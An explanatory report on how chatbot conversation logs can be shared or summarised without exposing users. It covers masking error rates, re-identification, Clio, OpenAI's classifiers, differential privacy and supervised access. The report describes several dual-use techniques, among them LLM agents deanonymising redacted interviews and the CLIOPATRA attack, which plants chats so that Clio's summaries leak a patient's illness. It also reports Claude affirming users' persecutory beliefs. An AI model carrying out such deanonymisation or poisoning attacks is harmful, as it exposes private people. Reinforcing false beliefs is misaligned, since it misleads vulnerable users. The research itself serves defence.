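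In the last step, people who did not do the masking try to identify someone from the masked text, and the collector fixes whatever gave that person away. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested such attacks with 15 configurations of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search. It concluded that standard anonymisation leaves a substantial risk. It also explored using records of the attacks to find the passages that need redacting, and warned that checking only an agent's final answer can be misleading, because the agent's searches may also leak details from the text.

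### What 95 per cent accuracy leaves behind

Suppose a collection has a million conversations, 50,000 of them contain an identifier, and software removes every identifier from 95 per cent of those. The other 2,500 would still contain at least one. If the software fully cleaned 99 per cent, 500 would remain. At 69 per cent, the rate the model achieved in the experts' check of shared chats, 15,500 would remain. In general, if a share *p* of *N* conversations contains an identifier and the software fully cleans a share *r* of those, *N* × *p* × (1 − *r*) conversations still contain one.

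The 95 per cent must refer to whole conversations. If it refers to single identifiers, more conversations would remain exposed, because each may contain several identifiers. In a conversation with five, the chance of catching them all is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If each of the 50,000 conversations had five, about 11,300 would still expose at least one.

A second program would reduce the 2,500 to 125 if it independently caught 95 per cent of what the first had missed, but two programs are likely to miss many of the same things, such as unusual names and nicknames. Reading a small sample is also a weak safeguard. Someone who read 1,000 random conversations from the cleaned million would expect to find two or three with an identifier, and would have an 8 per cent chance of finding none.

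Making the software stricter also makes it mask more text that identifies no one. If it wrongly masked something in 1 per cent of the 950,000 conversations without an identifier, it would damage 9,500 of them. Excessive masking has already made ChatGPT logs less useful as evidence in court.

### Why removing names is not enough

Masking every name perfectly would not make Maria anonymous. Suppose she lives in a city of 500,000 people, where one person in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 is pregnant, one in five has a small son and one in 200 has received an eviction notice this month. These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated. The city would have 5,000 nurses, about 100 of them pregnant, and about 20 of those would have a small son. The expected number who had also received an eviction notice is 0.1, so a nurse who fits the whole description is very probably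 the only one. No single fact identifies Maria, but a colleague who knew three of them might recognise her and learn the fourth.

In August 2006, AOL, an American internet company, published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced the usernames with numbers but kept each person's searches together. Within days, The New York Times had traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for local services and for people who shared her surname, and reporters identified her using little more than those searches and a phone book. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it.

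For a contest to improve its film recommendations, Netflix published more than 100 million ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, without their names. This data looked safer to release because it contained no text written by customers. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov described how to find a person in it. (Narayanan later called for transparency reports on chatbots.) They assumed that an attacker already knew a few of the person's ratings and roughly when they were made. They scored every record by how well it matched this information, giving more weight to films that few people had rated, and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second-best.

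Eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, were enough to single out 99 per cent of the records, even if the dates were off by up to two weeks. That figure measures how distinctive the records were, not how many people were identified. When the two researchers compared the data with a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb, they found two almost certain matches. For those two people, a handful of public reviews revealed a much longer list of films they had rated in private.

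A chatbot history combines the weaknesses of the AOL and Netflix releases. Like AOL's searches, it contains free text about someone's life, and like the Netflix records, it can hold hundreds of separate facts about the same person. After those releases, the effort needed to identify people protected most of them. Reporters had to follow up AOL's searches by hand, and the Netflix method needed data in neat columns.

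### Identifying people with language models

Language models have removed much of the effort of identifying people from their conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work. The next day a researcher at Northeastern University told Anthropic that some of the participants were identifiable. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) reports that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work, and that models with web search traced six of those 24 to the specific publication. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

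Being identified could have harmed some of the scientists. Some had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills, and others had described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer had told participants that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them. They could easily have taken that as a promise of anonymity, whatever the consent form said.

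A second team got similar results from the same interviews. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists. The true identities weren't available, so the researchers had to judge each match by hand. They judged nine correct and two wrong. In the other 22 cases, the agent refused or gave no name.

They had firmer evidence from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They chose 338 users who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, summarised their posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. Their agent identified 226 of the users correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had not hidden their identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

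People seem to be much easier to identify when they write about themselves, for example by discussing their careers, than when they discuss films. In a larger matching test, Lermen and colleagues set their system so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct. It then linked 45.1 per cent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method based on the Netflix attack. It found only 2.8 per cent of matches when linking Reddit users across film discussions.

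Chatbot logs are probably closer to the first case. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents redacted records of people's interactions with AI. The agents traced some of the records to specific individuals by checking small clues against public information. On the Netflix data, when given the least information about each person, agents identified 79.2 per cent of people, compared with 56 per cent for a traditional matching method. In another test, agents linked records to people without being asked to identify anyone. A researcher who gives an agent a log to summarise could therefore learn a user's name by accident.

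At $4 a person, trying to identify the people behind all 2,500 exposed conversations in the worked example would cost $10,000. A former partner or an employer would spend less, because they would already know whom they were looking for, but they could also identify the wrong person. About one in ten of the names the agent gave for Hacker News users were wrong, and a false match could leave another nurse having to explain a pregnancy and an eviction that were not hers.

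### Separating one person's chats

A publisher can reduce the risk by removing the code that links a user's conversations, so that someone who identifies Maria from one chat doesn't get the rest. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether software could restore such links. They considered a provider trying to recognise customers who reach its chatbot through an anonymising service, but anyone with a published collection and some chats whose author they know could try the same.

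Researchers sorted WildChat and a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents by date. They then tested whether an attacker who knew who had written the first three quarters of each collection could work out who had written the rest. Software turned each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looked for the closest conversation by a known user. It correctly matched at least one chat for 50 to 75 per cent of the programmers, but for at most about 10 per cent of WildChat users. Rewriting the text in a uniform style and replacing names with labels made almost no difference.

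At these rates, the software also wrongly recognised 10 per cent of the people it had never seen before. With 1,000 known WildChat users and 1,000 strangers, it would correctly recognise up to 100 of the first group and wrongly recognise about 100 of the second. The programmers were easier to recognise, but there were only about 30 of them, and a programmer may spend months on one project. So separating the chats seems to protect most ordinary users against this method, but not people who keep returning to the same specialised subject.

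Software can also guess traits that a person never states. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which donors had described their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to infer some of these facts from the rest. It recognised 89 per cent of the men but only half of the women, and none of the people aged 45 or over. It correctly identified the country of 95 per cent of the Indian users and 53 per cent of the Pakistani users. The country results are hard to interpret because the paper does not make clear whether the team had also removed place names.

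Much of this guessing relied on stereotypes. The model tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. A correct guess about gender or country narrows the group an attacker has to search, though it doesn't identify anyone by itself. A wrong guess can also do harm, for instance if an advertiser or employer acts on it.

### What heavier masking costs

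If a collector masks Maria's pregnancy, nobody can tell whether the chatbot should have mentioned the legal protection pregnant employees may have. If the collector unlinks her chats, nobody can see whether the chatbot became more flattering or began discouraging her from asking her sister for help.

Karnam and colleagues could study such changes because they had kept each donor's chats together. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from about 40 per cent in May 2024 to nearly 70 per cent by mid-2025. With unlinked chats, researchers could have seen that companion conversations had become more common, but not whether more people were having them or the same people were having more. Dated conversations without user codes would have been enough to measure some other trends, such as the rise from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent in the share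 of conversations in which participants followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to go next.

Splitting conversations into single messages would hide people better still, but it would make many replies impossible to judge. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) used simple rules to detect details such as a budget, a place or a correction, and compared the last message of each conversation with the earlier ones. Users had given at least one kind of detail earlier and not repeated it in the last message in 50 per cent of 670 commercial conversations and 45 per cent of 7,463 from a public research collection. Tannenbaum works for an AI search company, but the point is easy to accept, because if Maria's last message is "So can he do that?", a reader can't judge the answer without seeing the earlier messages.

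| What the collector keeps together | What a reviewer could still find | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| All of a user's chats | Slow changes over months, growing dependence, repeated bad advice | Hundreds of facts about one person |
| A user's chats within one month | Sudden changes, or a crisis that develops over several days | Fewer facts, although software may relink some months |
| Single conversations | Wrong answers, flattery and pressure within one chat | The facts in that chat |
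| Single messages | Topics and common requests | Usually little, unless the message itself is revealing |

Giving each user a new code every month would be a reasonable compromise for many purposes, but it would not have been enough to trace the change that lawyers for Adam Raine's family describe, which took several months. No single level of masking suits every study. A study of housing advice needs the region and the dates but not the user's other chats, while a study of dependence needs the other chats but could do without the town. Preparing a different version for each study reveals less than preparing one for everybody only if nobody can combine the versions, and publishers can't rely on that because anyone can download them all.

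### What European law counts as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so publishers have a strong reason to claim that their logs are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the regulation, has drafted new advice on when that claim is justified. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), dated 7 July, update a 2014 opinion. The board invited comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the details may change.

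Under the test, information is personal if it relates to a human being and someone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. For information to count as anonymous, the risk of identification must be "insignificant", but it need not be zero. Whoever assesses the risk has to consider the cost and time of identifying someone, the available technology and any other information that could help. An attempt that takes four minutes and costs 50 cents is hard to call disproportionate. The draft also advises against assuming that nobody would want to identify the people in the data, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.

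Whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. In the draft's example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute that cannot identify anyone from them. The extracts may be anonymous for the institute while remaining personal data for the hospital. A provider could try to use the same reasoning to give chatbot logs to a closed research team. It could not easily do so for logs on a public website, because it would have to consider everyone who might read them. In an earlier case about a press release, the EU's highest court took into account that investigative journalists would receive it and are better than most people at finding things out.

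The EDPB proposes three technical checks. No combination of details in the data should be unique to one person. Nobody should be able to link a record to information about the same person elsewhere. And nobody should be able to use the data to work out something meaningful about a particular individual. Data can pass this last check and still teach general lessons. If logs show that nurses often ask about night shifts, someone may guess that a nurse they know does too, but that guess doesn't depend on her own chats. The data would fail if someone could work out from Maria's own conversation that she is pregnant.

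Data counts as anonymous if it passes all three checks. If it fails one, it needs further assessment, but it may still qualify if nobody could realistically single a person out. Long conversations will almost always fail the first check, since each is a unique collection of details. Whether they also fail the legal test depends on what those details are and who can read them, and a chat about a spreadsheet formula, for example, may identify nobody.

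But if some people in a dataset are identifiable and the publisher doesn't handle their records separately, the whole set counts as containing personal data under the draft. By that standard, the million conversations in the worked example are not anonymous, because 2,500 of them still expose an identifier. The same would be true if software cleaned 99.9 per cent of the original 50,000 but the remaining 50 could still be traced to real people.

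Terms of use that forbid identifying people can support technical protection, but the draft doesn't treat them like a legal ban. ShareChat's licence, which forbids such attempts, would therefore not make the dataset anonymous by itself. Under the draft, organisations should also not describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people in it are still identifiable. Chatbot providers will need to be careful about this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both describe chats they keep as "de-identified".

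Publishing a conversation that fails the test can still be legal, but the GDPR applies, so the publisher needs a legal basis, such as consent, and has to meet stricter conditions for information about health and other sensitive matters. Maria could consent for herself, but it would be harder to find a legal basis for publishing what she wrote about her partner.

The board recommends rechecking anonymous data from time to time, because better technology and new sources of information can make it personal. Li expected this to happen with the scientists' interviews, since some of the papers the scientists discussed had not yet been published. An organisation can respond by masking more of the data or restricting access, but only while it controls every copy.

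## Publishing statistics and summaries instead of conversations

A provider can also keep the conversations private and publish only aggregate counts or summaries. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published reports of this kind, but they produce them differently.

### Clio: grouping chats and summarising the groups

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to analyse conversations without anyone reading them. The company has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

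First, a Claude model reads each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Ordinary code adds simpler facts, such as the number of messages. The instructions tell the model to leave out private details, so its answer for Maria might be "The user asked whether an eviction notice was valid".

Software then turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar lists together. Maria's chat would probably join other chats about tenancy, even if those users had worded their questions differently. Clio drops any group that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Without the minimum number of accounts, one user with many conversations could fill a whole group.

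For each remaining group, another model writes a title and a short summary from a sample of its members, again under instructions to omit anything private. A final model reads the summaries and removes any group whose description still reveals private information. This includes names, but also details that point to a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Clio also arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst could go from legal help to tenancy and then to eviction notices.

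The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so computing costs are no obstacle to regular reports.

Clio can find patterns that nobody had thought to count. It once grouped together conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. For this kind of safety work, the company turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The published results are less detailed. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and it can't prove that a problem is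 absent.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's main study of its users, has the same title as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of donated histories. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Privacy Filter, the program that also cleans chats for OpenAI's contractors, removed personal details. A language model then labelled each message from fixed lists, the longest of which had 333 categories, and none of the researchers read the messages. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages, which would have made clear what Maria meant by "So can he do that?"

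For part of the study, the team also used data on the occupations of about 130,000 users. An outside company held this data in a closed system that ran only calculations both sides had approved and released no results for groups of fewer than 100 users. A group of 99 anaesthetists, for example, would have been counted under "medical professionals" or left out of the results.

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role play for 0.4 per cent, which seems to contradict the idea that people mainly use chatbots for companionship. But ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so 1.9 per cent would be roughly 50 million a day.

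A classifier that can only assign labels from a fixed list can't put the name of Maria's landlord in a report, whereas Clio's free-form summaries could. But a fixed list also can't reveal a problem it has no label for. Maria's question would probably be labelled as a search for specific information or as how-to advice. These labels describe what users want, so they wouldn't show that the chatbot had got the notice period wrong. One of the classifiers did estimate whether users were satisfied, but Maria might have been satisfied with a wrong answer.

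The study left out people who had opted out of training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. There are good reasons for most of these exclusions, but they affect what the figures can show about harm. If Adam Raine had given his real age, the study would have excluded his conversations.

### What the companies have disclosed about harm

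OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of weekly users who might be in serious distress, but gave no head counts. It estimated that 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be at least 1.2 million people a week. Some users showed more than one kind of distress, so adding the categories together would count them more than once.

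Three months later, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reported on conversations that might weaken people's judgement. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for chats that could leave users with false beliefs, and chats in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. A small model screened out irrelevant chats, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

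| Finding | Share | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 1 in 1,400 |
| ChatGPT: explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 1 in 670 |
| ChatGPT: possible heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% of weekly users | 1 in 670 |
| Claude: severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
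| Claude: signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% of conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Claude: signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% of conversations | 1 in 5,600 |

The two companies' percentages can't be compared, because one is a share of users and the other is a share of conversations. If every user had ten conversations a week and 0.15 per cent of users had one troubling conversation each, 0.015 per cent of conversations would be troubling.

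Averages can also hide who is at risk. Sharma and colleagues rated at least one of the three risks as moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of conversations about health. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. Programming is a much smaller share of ChatGPT use, so ChatGPT's average may well be higher than Claude's.

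The summaries describe the chats behind some of these numbers. In one group, people asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to and sent its messages almost word for word. Some people who had sent messages that Claude drafted later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In another group, Claude confirmed users' belief that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. The signs of actual harm probably understate how much occurred, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back to tell it.

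Neither study gives readers enough information about the accuracy of its figures. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low percentages, and that some of the cases it counted would be false alarms. For example, if 0.10 per cent of users actually showed signs of suicidal planning, and the software caught 80 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 other users, it would report 0.15 per cent. Nearly half of the people it counted would be false alarms.

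Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every chat "mild" would be within one level of the human rating for all but the severe chats, which matter most here.

OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT's replies in these situations fell short of its standards 65 to 80 per cent less often than before. It did not publish either the earlier or the later rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people in a suicidal crisis still got a bad reply.

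These reports contain less about political influence. Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about American politics before the 2024 election. Most of the related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work, which its rules forbid. Tamkin and colleagues did not say how many accounts were involved or whether Claude's answers favored one side.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside groups used Clio to study their own questions. A Stanford University group found that people handed over consequential tasks in more than half of about 250,000 conversations, most often when they wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or money. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the person still set the direction of the work. These percentages depend on which tasks Claude classified as consequential.

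### Getting private details out of a summary

A seemingly harmless statistic can reveal one person's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium. The company withholds the third figure because it is too small, but anyone can work out from the other two that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a breach in itself, since the reader still doesn't know whose conversation it was.

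Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, demonstrated a more serious weakness. They built their own copy of Clio and attacked 100 invented medical chats, each hidden among 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. To learn the illness, the attacker planted chats designed to be grouped with the patient's and to make the summarising model mention the illness. A minimum group size offers little protection when nearly all its members are fake.

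When the system used Claude models, the best version of the attack identified the illness 39 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for guessing from the known details alone. With Qwen, a Chinese model family that Clio's instructions weren't designed for, the attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. A more cautious version of the attack answered only when it found the illness in a summary. With Claude, it answered for 17 per cent of the patients and was right every time. The final privacy check rejected none of the 163 summaries from which the researchers had already extracted an illness. It gave more than half of them the top score for privacy, partly because they contained no names.

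The attack became much less effective as the collection grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version found the illness of 26 per cent of patients in a collection of 1,000 chats, but only 2 per cent in a collection of 100,000.

Anthropic thinks such an attack is possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant the chats. It also takes a random sample of a huge number of conversations, and its staff read every summary before releasing it. Sampling is probably the best of these defences against someone who wants to know about one particular person. If a study used one conversation in 1,000, Maria's would have a 99.9 per cent chance of being left out, however many chats her former partner planted. But sampling wouldn't help much against an attacker who didn't mind whose secrets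 they found.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design and timing in advance. They also made a disguised version of the attack whose summaries look innocent, which would make it harder for staff to spot. Anthropic commissioned a privacy audit from a team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks to identify someone and could not. But that team worked from finished summaries and didn't plant any chats, so the audit doesn't settle whether the attack would work. Kairouz works at Google and helped to develop a rival method. That doesn't change the results, but it is a reason for somebody else to repeat the experiment on more realistic data.

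### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's protection depends largely on models identifying private information. Differential privacy, which Nicholas suggested for research on chatbot logs, instead relies on a mathematical limit. It adds noise so that any published result is nearly as likely with one person's data as without it.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take any two collections of data, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one has an extra record. A method *M* satisfies differential privacy if, for every set *E* of possible results,

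Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stricter. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails, and publishers usually set it very low, such as 1 in 100,000. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Maria's record as without it. If ε is 10, the limit rises to about 22,000 times, which is very weak protection. A "record" can be one conversation or everything a user has written, and the second choice protects people much better.

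Suppose a provider wants to publish how many conversations contained a wrong answer about eviction notices. It counts at most 20 conversations per user, so adding or removing Maria's conversations changes the total by at most 20. A common method is to add noise to the total from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the largest change one user can cause divided by ε, so it is 20 when ε is 1. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 28, and the noise falls between −60 and 60 about 95 per cent of the time.

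| True count | Standard deviation of the noise, as a share of the count | Range of the published figure, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 236% | −48 to 72 |
| 120 | 24% | 60 to 180 |
| 1,200 | 2.4% | 1,140 to 1,260 |
| 12,000 | 0.24% | 11,940 to 12,060 |

The noise barely changes a count of 12,000, but it makes a count of 12 unreliable. If there were really 12 cases, the provider would have a 27 per cent chance of publishing zero or a negative number, and if there were none, it would have the same chance of publishing 12 or more.

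Whether a fault is visible through the noise that differential privacy adds depends on the number of cases, not how rare they are. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong and the provider checks 1.2 billion, it will find about 120,000 cases, and the noise will be too small to notice. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the same fault would produce about ten cases, which the noise would hide. Differential privacy therefore makes it hardest to see harms that are new or local, or that affect only a few people.

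The limit of 20 conversations per person is also a problem because people in trouble may talk to a chatbot constantly. Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 people, which contained 4,761 conversations. A provider that counted at most 20 per person would have included no more than 380 of them.

Counting users would often be better. Each person can then change the total by only one, so with ε still at 1 the standard deviation falls to about 1.4, and a true count of 12 would usually be published as a number between 9 and 15. That would be accurate enough to show that something was wrong, but it wouldn't show how much time each person spent on it.

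Each release weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the provider published the conversation count every week with ε at 1, the total for a regular user would reach 52 by the end of the year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the provider would have to make the noise 52 times larger. The standard deviation would then be about 1,470, enough to make even a count of 12,000 imprecise. Monthly reports would need less noise, but people would learn about faults later.

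### Summaries with a guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy in Clio because, they said, noise is easy to add to a number but not to a sentence. Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, avoids the problem by never giving the conversations to the model that writes the summary.

The system first groups similar chats, adding noise so that no single chat has much influence on the groups' centres. It also adds noise to the size of each group before dropping the small ones. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model writes the summary from those keywords alone. Maria's chat might add "tenancy" and "eviction" to the count, but the final model would have no access to her landlord's letter.

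Liu and colleagues tested Urania on the public collection of a million chats from the Vicuna and Chatbot Arena sites. Without noise, Urania scored 0.91 for covering the topics found by a simplified version of Clio. That fell to 0.72 at the loosest privacy setting and 0.08 at the strictest, where the number of groups dropped from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, but unusual ones seem the most likely. A language model that compared the two systems' summaries chose Urania's more than 60 per cent of the time, though it gave both very low marks.

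Even the strictest setting gave fairly loose privacy protection. Its parts add up to an ε of about 5, which allows a result to be nearly 150 times as likely with a particular conversation in the data as without it. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so the worst-case ε for someone with 20 conversations in the data would be 100.

Still, the noise made the attack on summaries less reliable. Annamalai and colleagues tried their cautious attack on a version of Urania with ε at 25. In the Claude version, only 48 per cent of its answers were right, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated illness into the summary. Against Clio, all of its answers were right. With ε at 50 the figure rose to 65 per cent, and with Qwen the attack was right every time. The researchers chose these high values for the comparison and say the values would probably give too little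 protection in practice.

Google has begun to use the method on its own products. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) studies how people use Google's AI to make and edit images, and uses Urania to analyse what they typed. It says that summaries won't contain private data even if the keywords do. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, because it limits how much one record can change the result but doesn't rule out that a private detail will appear. Other researchers are trying to keep more information with the same protection. *SHIP* (2026), for example, presents a new method and compares it with several others, including Urania.

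### Companies reporting on themselves

Better privacy wouldn't make these reports more trustworthy, because the provider would still choose the question, the software used to answer it and when to publish the result. A company that wanted to look good could ask about homework and leave out suicide, define a harmful reply so narrowly that few replies qualified, or wait until a bad figure had improved. OpenAI published its figures on distress in an announcement that mainly reported that ChatGPT had become much better at dealing with it. The timing doesn't make the figures wrong, but OpenAI might have published them at a different time if it had had no improvement to announce.

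Anthropic concedes that laboratories often use their reports to answer their own questions rather than those of outside researchers, and that mistakes in Clio's categories are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them. In the trial with outside groups, it had to withhold one complete set of results from the University of Oxford because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading summaries.

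The errors can also make the company look worse. If a researcher asks Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them. Clio is instructed to prefer descriptions that state harmful behaviour clearly, so it may title a group of chats with ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises against using these summaries to claim that a harm is common. It recommends counting with fixed categories and using the summaries only to understand what the categories contain. Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on the topics of conversations, but not on judgements about Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings.

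The case for self-reporting is that only the provider can compute figures for all its users, and that providers have published some findings that reflect badly on them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of weakening their judgement. They also found that such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave feedback could explain this. A company that cared only about its image would probably not have published either finding. But one honest report doesn't show that the company's next report will be complete, or that its competitors have measured the same risks.

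Companies should publish enough for others to check their results. Narayanan and Kapoor asked them to define each harm and explain how they detect it, and recent studies partly do this. Chatterji and colleagues published most of their classifiers' instructions, along with the labels their software gave to 100,000 public WildChat messages, so anyone can compare those labels with their own. Sharma and colleagues also released their instructions. Comparing labels is a useful test of the software, but software that works on WildChat may not work elsewhere. Some of the outside groups' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because people use the two services differently.

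A checkable report would also give the numbers behind each percentage. It might state that the provider drew 2 million conversations at random in March, that its software identified 4,000 as questions about eviction, and that lawyers read 500 of the replies and found 15 wrong. Readers could then work out an error rate of 3 per cent, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. They would also need to know which users the provider excluded and how many eviction questions the software missed.

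The provider should fix the publication dates in advance, so that it can't wait for better news. When it changes its software, it should run the old and new versions on the same month's conversations. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a fall in suicidal conversations is real or comes from a new definition. OpenAI has warned that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones. These steps wouldn't prove that the provider had drawn its sample fairly, so someone from outside would have to check the sample.

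### How much companies publish

Few companies publish much about how people use their chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a yearly ranking, scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information, from the data they train on to the effects of their products. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Use of the models and its effects were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

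IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. So the companies with the most popular chatbots disclose much less than IBM, which sells mainly to businesses. Part of the fall since 2024 may come from the team rewriting the questions and adding companies it had not scored before. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. The team finished scoring by October 2025, so the results can't reflect Anthropic's 2026 studies and probably miss OpenAI's figures on distress.

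Governments increasingly require AI companies to disclose some information, but Wan and colleagues concluded that how much a company published still depended mainly on how much it cared about transparency. For many of the subjects on which companies disclosed least, the researchers did not expect market pressure to bring improvement, and they suggested that governments consider intervening.

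## Supervised access for researchers and auditors

Anyone who doubts a provider's figures needs to see some of the conversations behind them. Supervised access would let a few approved people do that without publishing anything Maria wrote. Medical researchers already work with equally private records, and the Center for Humane Technology cites three of their systems as models. But those systems hold mostly codes and measurements rather than free text like chats.

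### Designs borrowed from medicine

The most familiar design is a secure room, which in practice is usually a server that researchers reach through a restricted connection. They can read and analyse de-identified logs there but can't copy them out. Supervised access can work on a large scale. In France, the committee that examines researchers' requests for access to confidential official data already handles nearly 750 a year and covers 579 sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, a report on a meeting in Paris in November 2026.

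Someone studying tax records can run a program on a million rows without looking at a single taxpayer, but to tell whether a chatbot gave someone the right answer, a person has to read the conversation. The operator can stop readers from taking away files but not from remembering a pregnant nurse with an eviction notice, so it would be sensible not to give them logs from their own town. The server holding the logs should also have no connection to the web, because AI agents with web search have identified people from redacted text. Researchers could still use a language model installed on the server.

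A query system such as the US drug regulator's Sentinel gives researchers even less access to the records, because they get only answers to their queries. Medical records suit this approach because they contain standard codes for drugs and diagnoses, so a computer can count the people who took a certain drug and then had a stroke. Chatbot logs have no such code for an error like getting a notice period wrong. Each provider would first have to label its logs with the same software, and a researcher who saw only the counts couldn't tell whether the labels were right.

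Two queries that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose one shows that 41 nurses in a city asked about eviction, and another shows that 40 nurses who were not pregnant did. Subtracting reveals that exactly one pregnant nurse asked, which could identify Maria. Refusing to count small groups wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are fairly large. Adding random noise to the counts would make the subtraction unreliable.

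An independent archive of chats donated by users would let researchers work without the provider. The archive could follow its donors for years, as UK Biobank follows the health of half a million volunteers. Approved researchers anywhere in the world can study UK Biobank's data. The European Genome-phenome Archive holds genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies and shares it only under strict consent terms. A chat archive could also attach conditions to each donation, so that a donor could allow research on mental health but not on advertising.

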